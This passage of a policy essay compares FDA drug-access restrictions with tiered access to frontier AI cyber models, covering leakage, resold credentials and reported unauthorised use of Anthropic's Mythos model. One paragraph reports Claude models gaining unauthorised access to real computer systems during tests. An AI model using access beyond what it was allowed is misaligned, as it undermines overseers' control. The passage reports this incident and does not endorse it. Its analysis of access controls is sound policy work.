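| Patients with a prescription in a given month | 810,000 to 830,000 | Little changed |
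| Patients starting treatment in December | 46,500 | More than 48,200 |

ABC News' *More doctors can prescribe a leading addiction treatment* reports that the number of prescribers rose by 27 percent, but the number of people filling prescriptions rose by only about 2 percent. In Massachusetts, *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found no change in total prescriptions. An earlier, smaller reform had also achieved little. In April 2021 the government dropped the training requirement for clinicians treating up to 30 patients. In the communities that researchers followed, the number of patients a year later was 1.7 percent above the expected trend in Massachusetts and no higher than expected in Kentucky, New York and Ohio.

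The waiver may have been a minor obstacle compared with the others. Insurers made treatment difficult, some pharmacies didn't stock the drug, and some doctors thought patients with addiction took up too much time. Or two decades of requiring special permission may have taught most doctors to see addiction treatment as somebody else's job, and one year was too short to change their minds. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because there is no comparison group of American doctors who never needed a waiver. They do show that abolishing a restriction may not quickly bring back the use it discouraged.

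Practical help seems to have done more. The Michigan Opioid Collaborative offered free consultations and training to local clinicians, and expanded gradually across the state's counties. The numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply soon after it reached a county, but not in counties still waiting. This staggered rollout provides more convincing evidence than a national before-and-after comparison, though the organisers may have started in counties where clinicians were already keen.

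### Clozapine after 36 years

FDA approved clozapine in 1989 for schizophrenia that other drugs hadn't helped. The drug can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections, and eight patients in Finland had died in the 1970s. The manufacturer therefore supplied clozapine only to patients who had regular blood tests. In 2015 FDA approved a single REMS for all manufacturers that required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified.

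FDA ended the programme in June 2025, even though the drug's risk never reaches zero (FDA, 2025). The risk is greatest in roughly the first 18 weeks of treatment, and FDA still tells doctors to monitor patients' blood. Since 1989, however, doctors had come to understand the risk better, and medical schools and health systems had built the tests into their training and routines. FDA concluded that the drug's label was now enough to manage the risk.

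FDA gave no date when the programme stopped being necessary, but it kept the rules in force for more than three years after saying it would tolerate pharmacists who ignored a central part of them. In November 2021 the manufacturers introduced a new version of the programme, and callers to its help line faced such long waits that FDA told pharmacists it wouldn't object if they dispensed clozapine without authorization. The agency began a full re-evaluation in September 2023. Its advisers voted 14–1 to end the programme in November 2024, after hearing testimony that delays had led to hospital stays and suicide attempts, as *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports. In February 2025, FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part.

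The rate of new clozapine prescriptions has risen since the REMS ended in 2025, though it is hard to say why. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) used records from 62 American healthcare organisations. New prescriptions averaged 9.9 per 10,000 patient-months before the REMS ended and 15.0 afterwards, climbing gradually to 26.5 in April 2026. The average number of new patients fell from 154 a month to 140, but the rate still rose because the number of eligible patients in the database fell faster. Some of the apparent increase may therefore reflect changes in whose records the database captured. The share of patients taking clozapine rose only from 6 to 7 percent, while an estimated 20 to 30 percent of people with schizophrenia might benefit from it.

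Clozapine is an extreme case, but strict restrictions generally last longer than the number of ended programmes suggests. Many of those programmes had required only a patient leaflet, for which FDA decided in 2011 that it no longer needed a REMS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017). Between March 2017 and May 2023, the total number of active programmes fell from 77 to 63, but the number with safe-use elements, the stricter kind, rose from 44 to 59.

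### How drug makers used restrictions against competitors

Some companies had a financial reason to keep a restriction. To sell a generic drug, a company must prove that it works in the body like the brand-name version, which requires samples of that version. It would normally buy them from a wholesaler, but under restricted distribution the wholesaler can sell only to authorised customers, so the generic company has to ask the manufacturer whose sales it hopes to take. The generic maker Amneal asked for samples of one restricted drug in December 2013 and still hadn't received them in June 2016. By March 2017, the FDA had received about 150 inquiries from companies that had trouble getting samples.

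Manufacturers said they worried about safety and about being sued if a competitor mishandled a dangerous drug. These are reasonable concerns for a drug such as thalidomide. FDA couldn't make a manufacturer sell samples, but it could review a generic company's safety plan and confirm in writing that supplying them wouldn't breach the restrictions. A manufacturer that still refused after receiving such a letter had a much weaker safety argument.

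Brand and generic companies also had to agree on a shared safety programme before the generic could go on sale, unless FDA waived the rule. They could spend years arguing over costs, liability and confidential information. Celgene, which made thalidomide, had patented parts of its system for distributing the drug safely, so a competitor might need a licence to copy them.

The best-known estimate of the damage is $5.4 billion a year, with the federal government bearing a third. It comes from a 2014 study that the generic manufacturers' trade association paid for, and it includes distribution limits that companies had adopted without any order from FDA. The brand-name industry replied that REMS programmes were rare and that forced sales would weaken safety. In 2012, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that a package of measures, including a rule on access to samples, would save federal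 health programmes $753 million over ten years. That is about $75 million a year, compared with the federal share of $1.8 billion a year implied by the trade association's study. The two figures measure different things, because the budget office estimated what one bill would recover and the study estimated the whole loss, but the gap is wide enough that $5.4 billion is best treated as an interested party's estimate.

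The law already forbade manufacturers from using safe-use elements to block a generic, but generic companies had no quick way to enforce the ban. The CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, gave them the right to sue for samples. A court can order the manufacturer to sell enough of the drug on commercially reasonable terms, and to pay the generic company's legal costs and a further sum.

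### Whether AI developers have the same incentive

An AI developer can also gain by refusing access to a competitor, though it has less power than a drug manufacturer. A generic company can't enter the market without samples, but a rival AI laboratory can release its own model without Anthropic's permission or a copy of Mythos. Start-ups that build products on someone else's model are more vulnerable. If a developer sells its own security service, it has a commercial incentive to delay approval for a start-up that offers a better one, and it can cite safety as the reason.

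In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht identifies two other commercial motives for restricting access. Distillation can leave a developer only months to recover what it spent on a new model before competitors catch up, so Leicht expects stricter identity checks and tighter default access. Computing power is also scarce, and each additional customer for a frontier model uses expensive chips, which makes a short customer list attractive even when nobody is worried about misuse.

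Leicht argues from incentives and doesn't document a case in which a developer used a safety rule to exclude a competitor. The developers' conduct fits more than one explanation. Anthropic's campaign against distillation protects its revenue, but it may also keep dangerous skills from spreading. OpenAI's ban on reselling Daybreak access stops customers from competing with its chosen partners and from passing the model to people OpenAI hasn't vetted. Both companies also lose sales whenever they turn away an honest customer, and both widened their programmes within months, which a simple plan to keep competitors out doesn't easily explain.

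It would be reasonable to suspect a developer's motives if it refused independent security companies but gave its own sales team or favoured partners the same capability on easier terms, or if it kept a restriction long after open models had matched the restricted capability. Drug manufacturers' behaviour became easier to judge once the FDA could say in writing that a sale was safe. No outside body does this for AI customers, and a start-up that is refused access has no equivalent of the CREATES Act.

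### Checking four predictions against 2026

If AI restrictions follow the pattern of drug restrictions, small organisations will drop out, urgent work will be delayed, the restrictions will outlast their purpose, and established companies will benefit. The evidence from 2026 supports some of these predictions better than others.

Small organisations drop out because much of the work of applying is the same regardless of an organisation's size. Suppose an application takes 20 hours. That comes to 16 minutes per user for a team with 75 approved users, while a consultant who works alone spends the full 20 hours. The consultant is also less likely to have a compliance officer, or a recent client report to submit.

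techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior product engineer, describes this kind of discouragement. The engineer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product the engineer was working on. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting several business days for an exemption, handing over a passport or other ID, giving up any exemption from data retention, and perhaps still being rejected. One angry post can't show how many people feel this way, but people who feel this way may never apply, and the developer's refusal statistics would then miss them. The low take-up of the buprenorphine waiver suggests that this group could be large.

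Delays in AI access seem to affect urgent work, partly because a user may discover the need for approval only when a filter blocks a task. The engineer techtipsy wanted to know whether attackers could adapt a published exploit to attack techtipsy's own services, which is most urgent to find out on the day the exploit appears. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is slow when an attacker can act within hours, and actual waits may be longer.

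Approved AI users should have an easier time than isotretinoin patients because they don't need a new authorization each month, but their work can still be interrupted. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from July, verified researchers complained that the same request could get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said that researchers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Unpredictable refusals are harder for a security team to plan around than a two-week application, because they may come halfway through an incident.

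Both accounts concern security, so they don't show how the biology programmes treat applicants. A biologist without an institution, or at a small company with no biosafety committee, would probably face the same fixed burden. Testing this would require developers to publish how many applicants they refuse and how long decisions take, by field and organisation size.

The prediction that restrictions will persist has been the least accurate so far. The June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI has relaxed safeguards on several older models for its lower approved tier, and it abandoned its review of GPT-3 applications after about two years. An AI developer has a reason to loosen restrictions because it earns more when more people use its model, whereas a drug manufacturer facing generic competition may have no such reason. But the cyber programmes are less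 than a year old, which is too young to compare them with clozapine. New models also enter at the most restricted tier as older ones move to easier tiers, so a researcher who always needs the latest model will always face the strictest checks.

There is better support for the prediction that established companies gain. In May Leicht pointed out that Anthropic had first offered Mythos to a limited group of American corporations, leaving out security start-ups and allied governments. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the June export controls then barred users abroad even from the public model. Anthropic has since opened its lower tiers to far more applicants, so Leicht's evidence is partly out of date. At the top tier, though, the US government still helps review each applicant. A foreign electricity company may reasonably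 wonder whether it will be treated the same as an American one, and finding out would require figures on approvals by country.

Some of the gains may go to companies outside the American programmes. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told reporters that refusals push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models such as GLM, according to InternetUA. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, which trades in software exploits, said his colleagues already look for flaws and write exploits on local systems, but his reason was that they want to keep valuable secrets on their own computers. Looser filters on a hosted model therefore might not bring them back.

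### Ways to reduce the burden

The most direct remedy is to build the check into the software that doctors and pharmacists normally use. In slides in the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *Challenges and Opportunities for REMS Integration, Innovation, and Modernization* (2022), FDA officials described programmes that still ran outside that software, on telephone calls and faxes. They also cited interviews in which 54 percent of patients and caregivers had met obstacles unrelated to insurance.

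HL7's *US Medication Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) FHIR IG*, a draft technical standard, describes an alternative. When a doctor selects a restricted drug, the record system contacts the programme, which can warn that the doctor's enrolment has lapsed or that the patient hasn't enrolled. It can fill in parts of the form from the patient's record and look up laboratory results. A busy doctor can save the task for later.

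When a filter blocks a request, a coding tool could similarly let the user prove control of the affected system on the spot, then unlock help with that system alone. The engineer whose security repair was blocked claimed to have such proof. This wouldn't suit the most dangerous tasks, but it would be enough for many repairs. Publishing a technical standard doesn't guarantee that companies will adopt it. An earlier standard for electronic prescriptions included four kinds of REMS message, but the companies that sell prescribing software hadn't adopted them.

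Shared certification would spare users from proving the same facts to every developer. In medicine, a shared REMS lets a doctor certify once for a brand-name drug and all its generics. But only 8 of the 77 programmes active in March 2017 were shared, and negotiations over shared programmes gave manufacturers another way to delay competitors. A shared AI certificate should therefore come from a body that the largest developers don't control, and a new developer should be able to accept it without their consent. Each developer should also have its own way to check the certificate, so that one fault can't lock out every user, as happened to isotretinoin patients in 2021.

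Small applicants may also need help. The Michigan programme suggests that free advice can help more than shorter training. A professional association or a national cyber agency could help small firms prepare applications, write safe testing procedures and keep the right records. In an emergency, developers could grant a few days of provisional access to a user who has already passed an identity check, with full logging and a named target. The FDA made a broader exception when it let pharmacists dispense clozapine without authorization, because patients who suddenly stop taking the drug can relapse.

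AI developers could also check new accounts closely and ease the checks over time. Clozapine is riskiest in the first months of treatment, so several countries test patients' blood less often after that. But a clean record is weaker evidence about a customer than about a patient, because an attacker can behave well for a year and then misuse the account. A long clean record would justify fewer forms and faster decisions, but the developer should keep the monitoring that catches a sudden change.

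Restrictions also need an expiry date. REMS law requires periodic assessments, but these don't end a restriction. FDA can drop the assessments after three years if it considers the drug's risks well managed, and the restriction may still continue. Under an expiry rule, each restriction would lapse unless the developer published a reason to renew it. Six months would be a sensible first period for a cyber restriction, because open models trail by about four to seven months. When the period ended, verified defenders would get the restricted function unless the developer showed that open models still couldn't match it.

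## What restricted drugs suggest about access by people outside the rules

The burden on honest users is easier to justify if a restriction keeps the product from the people it is meant to exclude. Leakage is access or use that gets past the restriction. It can happen through an authorised person, as when an enrolled doctor prescribes a drug to a patient who shouldn't have it, or outside the authorised channel, as when a website sells the drug without a prescription. Stricter enrolment might change what the doctor does, but it can't affect a website that never enrolled.

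### Fast-acting fentanyl and the patients who should not get it

Some of the best evidence on leakage through authorised people concerns fast-acting fentanyl, a class of lozenges, tablets and sprays that includes Subsys. The FDA approved these drugs only for cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have built up a tolerance. Even one dose can dangerously slow breathing in someone without that tolerance. The programme's training material defines tolerance as taking the equivalent of at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day for at least a week.

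In the shared programme, which took full effect in March 2012, the pharmacy's software confirmed only that the patient, pharmacy and prescriber were enrolled (Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, 2013, *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) for Transmucosal*). The pharmacy had to rely on the doctor to determine whether the patient was tolerant.

Two studies published within six weeks of each other in early 2019 seem to disagree about how well this worked. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) found a lasting improvement in who got the drugs. The study examined about 99,600 fast-acting fentanyl prescriptions in 2010 to 2014 claims from Medicare Part D, the federal drug benefit for older and disabled people. It used an interrupted time series, which fits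 a trend to the months before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. The percentages in the table are relative changes.

| Measure | Before March 2012 | When the programme began | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-acting fentanyl prescriptions per 100,000 members | Falling 1.0% a month | Fell 26.7% | Rose 2.0% a month |
| All opioid prescriptions per 100,000 members | Roughly flat | No significant change | Fell 0.36% a month |
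| Share of fentanyl prescriptions for patients without cancer | Falling 0.29% a month | No significant change | No significant change in trend |
| Share of first fentanyl prescriptions for patients without known tolerance | 30% on average | Fell 22.5% | Fell 1.98% a month |

Total prescribing stayed low for about a year. By the end of 2014 it had climbed almost to its old level, according to *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate* in Psychiatric News. The number of prescribers didn't recover, so fewer clinicians were writing more prescriptions each. The rise in prescribing coincided with growing sales of Subsys, whose maker was bribing prescribers. Fleischman and colleagues also cite reports that the company guided doctors and patients through the programme's requirements, which may have weakened the programme's effect.

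At first the programme reduced prescribing by about 27 percent both for patients with cancer and for those without, so it kept the drug from some of the people FDA had approved it for. When the researchers defined cancer more broadly, the share of prescriptions for patients without it fell by 7.2 percent, then rose again. The lasting fall in prescribing to patients without known tolerance is more encouraging, because those patients faced the greatest danger. Other changes in opioid policy may explain part of that fall, and the study covered only Medicare patients.

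Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) reached a much harsher conclusion in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release*. They obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents through a freedom-of-information request, including six of the manufacturers' assessments of the programme. In the four-year assessment, the manufacturers analysed insurance claims and found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51 percent, were not tolerant. A year later, the figure ranged from 34.6 to 55.4 percent, depending on the product.

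Lack of training explains little of this. In the first-year survey, only about 12 percent of prescribers wrongly said that non-tolerant patients could have these drugs. The true share may be higher, since about 6 percent of those invited took part and each was paid $125. But even a well-informed doctor may not check what a patient has been taking, or may decide that the rule is too strict.

The manufacturers could warn, suspend or remove prescribers who broke the rules. They monitored prescribers through sources such as the programme's database and reports to its call centre. From the second year onwards, they found no prescriptions for non-tolerant patients through this monitoring and reported removing no prescribers. But their insurance data suggested that thousands of these patients had received prescriptions.

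FDA was slow to act, and it had already weakened one of the checks. Prescribers originally signed a form that said "My patient is opioid tolerant". After the manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement, FDA replaced this with a statement that the prescriber understood which patients counted as tolerant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new statement even if the patient was not tolerant.

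FDA asked the manufacturers to track improper prescriptions in August 2014, requested an analysis of insurance claims a year later, and asked for more detail in November 2016. It did not conclude until December 2017 that the programme was missing its overall goal and most of its objectives. FDA had received seven assessments by August 2018, when it asked its advisers whether the programme was working. *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program* (Brennan, 2019) reports that FDA told prescribers to document each patient's tolerance in March 2019, seven years after the programme began.

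The two studies are compatible, because one measured the change in the share of patients outside the rules and the other measured the share itself. If a third of patients are outside the rules and that share falls by a fifth, more than a quarter are still outside them. The studies also defined tolerance differently. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of several periods, from 7 to 90 days, before their first fentanyl prescription. The manufacturers required at least seven continuous days at a sufficient dose immediately beforehand. A patient who had taken large doses until two weeks before the prescription could therefore count as tolerant under the first definition but not the second.

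*Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* (Jeffery, Chaisson and colleagues, 2020) supports both findings. It also defined tolerance as a sufficient opioid dose on each of the previous seven days. In claims from a large private insurer, 64 percent of patients starting fast-acting fentanyl between 2007 and 2016 showed prior tolerance, and the share rose by 18.4 percentage points over the period. For fentanyl skin patches, which doctors could prescribe without enrolling, the share was 30.9 percent.

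High-dose, long-acting oxycodone complicates the comparison with patches, which seems to favour the restricted programme. Doctors didn't have to enrol to prescribe that drug either, yet 84 percent of patients starting it showed opioid tolerance, and the share rose by 12.2 percentage points. So doctors may have become more careful with strong opioids generally. The programme probably reduced the most dangerous prescribing, but by the strict definition roughly a third to a half of patients were still outside the rules. The true share may be somewhat lower, because claims data miss opioids that patients paid for in cash.

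### Programmes that could not show they worked

The fentanyl programme at least produced figures that outsiders could eventually examine. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees FDA, examined whether other programmes could show results. The resulting report, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013), covers 49 programmes that had submitted at least one assessment.

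FDA had found that 7 of the 49 programmes met all their goals and 21 didn't. It couldn't tell for 17, and its reviews of the other four gave no conclusion. Of the 19 programmes with safe-use elements, only one met all its goals and eight didn't. FDA couldn't tell for another eight, and its reviews of the remaining two gave no conclusion.

Much of the difficulty came from missing information. In 23 of the 49 assessments, companies left out something FDA had requested, and FDA had no power to compel them to supply it. One company didn't report how many pharmacies had lost their authorisation for breaking the rules, which is among the most useful facts for measuring leakage. FDA had also found 22 deficiencies in earlier assessments of some of these programmes, and 19 reappeared in the next round.

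These results don't mean that most restricted drugs were reaching the wrong people. The programmes were at most a few years old, and meeting every goal is a demanding standard. Those that failed usually did so because patients or prescribers knew too little about the risks. Companies can measure that knowledge with a survey, but it is harder to measure how often drugs reach people outside the rules, and companies have less reason to look.

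The fentanyl programme had a similar weakness. FDA and the manufacturers agreed that 65 percent correct answers would show adequate understanding, but Rollman and colleagues found no numerical target for reducing harm. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting how many customers it has verified. It would be more informative to publish the share of approved accounts that an outside auditor found breaking the rules, and how long the developer took to close those accounts. The developer should set targets for both before it starts, before it knows which results will look good.

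### Sellers who skip the prescription

Even a programme that perfectly controlled its own doctors and pharmacies would miss drugs that people get elsewhere. Pergolizzi and colleagues warned of this in 2013, when the fentanyl programme was a year old. They cite a federal report that lists robberies during transport, thefts from pharmacies and hospitals, and "rogue" internet pharmacies as sources of diverted drugs. They also cite a national survey in which 71 percent of people who used prescription opioids non-medically got them from a friend or relative. The survey covered opioids generally, most of which had no strict programme, so it is weak evidence of how often patients shared restricted fentanyl.

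The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy reported in 2013 that about 97 percent of the more than 10,000 online drug sellers it had reviewed didn't follow pharmacy laws or its own standards. Many didn't require a valid prescription. That is a percentage of websites, not sales, so a few lawful pharmacies could still have had most of the customers.

Isotretinoin was also sold online, and in March 2007, a year after iPLEDGE became compulsory, FDA launched a web page to warn people who searched for it there. A buyer who found a careless overseas seller could avoid all of the programme's checks, and might receive counterfeit capsules. iPLEDGE would have no record of the sale, so its figures could look better as more patients left for such websites. Similarly, an AI developer has no record of what attackers do after they switch to open models.

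### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted cyber model, on 7 April. Anthropic had announced the model and introduced Project Glasswing that same day.

Anthropic has confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, a spokesperson says the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment. Anthropic had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It didn't confirm in its statement when the access began, how long it lasted or what the users did.

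Those details come from Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the source said the group had used the model regularly since 7 April, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The screenshots and demonstration are good evidence that the group had access, but weaker evidence of how it used the model at other times. The Next Web describes the group as a private Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased models, and says a contractor's employee seems to have been involved.

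Bloomberg reported that the group still had access when the story came out, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had noticed the access before Bloomberg did, or when the access ended.

If the report is right, the group didn't get in through a Glasswing partner, so the choice of partners was not at fault. The access seems to have begun with someone a supplier had authorised for other work. In the drug system, that person would be closer to a worker in the manufacturer's warehouse than to a dishonest prescriber. Vetting customers can't prevent this kind of leak, so a developer also needs to decide which contractors can reach a restricted model and monitor their use as closely as any customer's.

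Contractors were also involved in separate incidents that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A contractor's misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. No outsider got to use a restricted model, so these cases weren't leakage, but they suggest that a developer's controls depend heavily on how well its suppliers set up their systems.

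### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

Most unauthorized access to AI is probably more ordinary than the Mythos case. People share accounts with colleagues, and thieves steal and sell login details. In June 2023 the security company Group-IB reported that criminal marketplaces had offered data from more than 100,000 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins. Those were ordinary accounts, many probably free, and some of the stolen passwords would no longer have worked.

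Organised groups can resell access to AI. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI Service, and reselling the access with instructions for producing harmful images. The customers were not at fault, except that some had left their credentials exposed. Stopping the use of stolen accounts requires better sign-in security and quick detection of unusual use. The reseller networks that Anthropic blamed for distillation used accounts they had opened fraudulently, so stopping them requires checks at enrolment.

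This evidence does not show how often people share or resell accounts in the vetted cyber programmes. OpenAI's hardware keys should make account theft harder, but they do less to stop a member from selling access. Resale may be more attractive to a member than to a patient with restricted tablets, because the member can sell answers every day and still keep the account.

### One leak among 3,000 people

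A developer that gives enough people access should expect some of them to leak, and a simple calculation supports this. After the Mythos report, David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

Suppose that 3,000 people have access and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent, and the average number of leaks is three. The 0.1 percent is invented, since nobody has published a real rate.

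| People with access | Yearly chance that each one leaks | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.01% | 26% |

Better vetting helps, but it can't prevent every leak. To reduce the yearly chance of any leak among 3,000 people to 5 percent, each person's risk would have to be about 1 in 58,000. A thorough background check can't reliably distinguish someone with that risk from someone ten times as likely to leak.

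The risks are unlikely to be independent, because people in one organisation share managers, devices and bad habits. In an extreme case, the 3,000 people might belong to 100 teams of 30, each of which leaks all its accounts or none. If each team had a 0.1 percent risk, the chance of any leak would fall to about 10 percent, but a single leak would release 30 accounts, so the expected number of leaked accounts would still be three. Vetting organisations, including contractors, therefore matters even if every employee has passed an individual check.

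Some leakage is almost certain, so the number of leaks is a poor measure of how well a programme works. The amount each leak releases matters more. For a hosted model, total leaked use is roughly the number of leaked accounts, multiplied by the requests each can make in a day and the number of days before the provider closes them.

| Illustrative case | Leaked accounts | Daily requests per account | Days before closure | Total requests |
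|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten leaks, caught within a day | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One leak, caught after two weeks | 1 | 100 | 14 | 1,400 |
| One leak with a much higher daily limit | 1 | 5,000 | 14 | 70,000 |

The developer with ten leaks has done the least damage, though its record looks the worst. It may have found more leaks because it looks harder for them. Judging developers only by their count of leaks would give them a reason to stop looking, and they could then report a reassuring zero, as the fentanyl manufacturers did from their monitoring.

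Bloomberg's story appeared two weeks after the Mythos access reportedly began. If the users avoided cyber work, the harm was probably slight. An attacker could have used those two weeks to build exploits and kept them after losing the account. Request limits don't fully address this, because one good exploit may be enough. Limiting which systems an account can target would help more, as would alerts for dangerous output. None of these controls would apply to someone who stole the model's weights.

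### What to expect from AI, and where attackers change the picture

The fentanyl record suggests that the effect of tiered access will peak early and then weaken. Approved customers will learn which descriptions of their work succeed, and consultants or the developer's own sales staff may help them. Total use could recover even if few customers are approved, as happened with fentanyl. Developers should watch for accounts whose use grows unusually fast, particularly when the customer's business hasn't grown to match.

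A customer's signature will probably achieve little unless it commits them to something a reviewer can check. FDA's original fentanyl form included a claim about a particular patient, while the revised form covered what the doctor understood. Similarly, "I understand that I may test only authorised systems" is weaker than "the owner of this system has authorised this test", followed by the system's address and the owner's name. A customer could sign the first statement truthfully and still go on to test an unauthorised system.

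Reviews also have to be much faster than FDA's. FDA usually took eight months or more to respond to the fentanyl assessments, which is longer than open models usually take to catch up with restricted ones. A developer that took as long to correct a faulty restriction might fix it only after attackers could use an open model instead.

Like the rest of the drug record, the fentanyl studies are less useful for understanding people who mean harm. Most doctors who prescribed fentanyl to non-tolerant patients were presumably trying to relieve pain, and few would have tried hard to get around an effective check. The decline in such prescribing therefore can't show how well a similar check would work against a criminal group.

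An average leak rate can also understate the risk when attackers look for weak points. A yearly rate of 0.1 percent among 3,000 people could mean that 30 of them each have a 10 percent chance of leaking and the rest have almost none. A drug programme can count the errors and judge whether the total is tolerable, but an attacker will search for those 30 people and try to bribe, deceive or impersonate them, which raises the risk well above the historical average. In the Insys case, a seller similarly looked for the prescribers most willing to take its money.

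One failure of access control can also do more damage with AI than with drugs. When a doctor prescribes fentanyl wrongly, the harm falls mainly on that patient and perhaps a few people who share the drug. A person with an effective exploit can attack thousands of organisations. A leakage rate that would be a great achievement in medicine could therefore be unacceptable for a model with serious cyber skills.

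Lindner went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get into Mythos, China already had. That is a guess, because the forum's success suggests that a well-funded intelligence service could have gotten in but isn't evidence that one did. Defenders could reasonably plan for such a breach without claiming that it has happened.

Attackers also hide their results. Researchers could identify patients who received fentanyl without being opioid-tolerant because pharmacies billed insurers for the drugs, whether or not the doctor had followed the rules. No comparable record exists of what people do with a leaked AI account, and their activity may look like a verified customer's plausible work in the developer's logs. Developers could pay independent investigators to look for restricted accounts on criminal marketplaces and try to buy access. Security firms that investigate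 attacks could report signs that a restricted model helped. Both sources would miss some leaks, but they could reveal others that the developer's own monitoring had missed.
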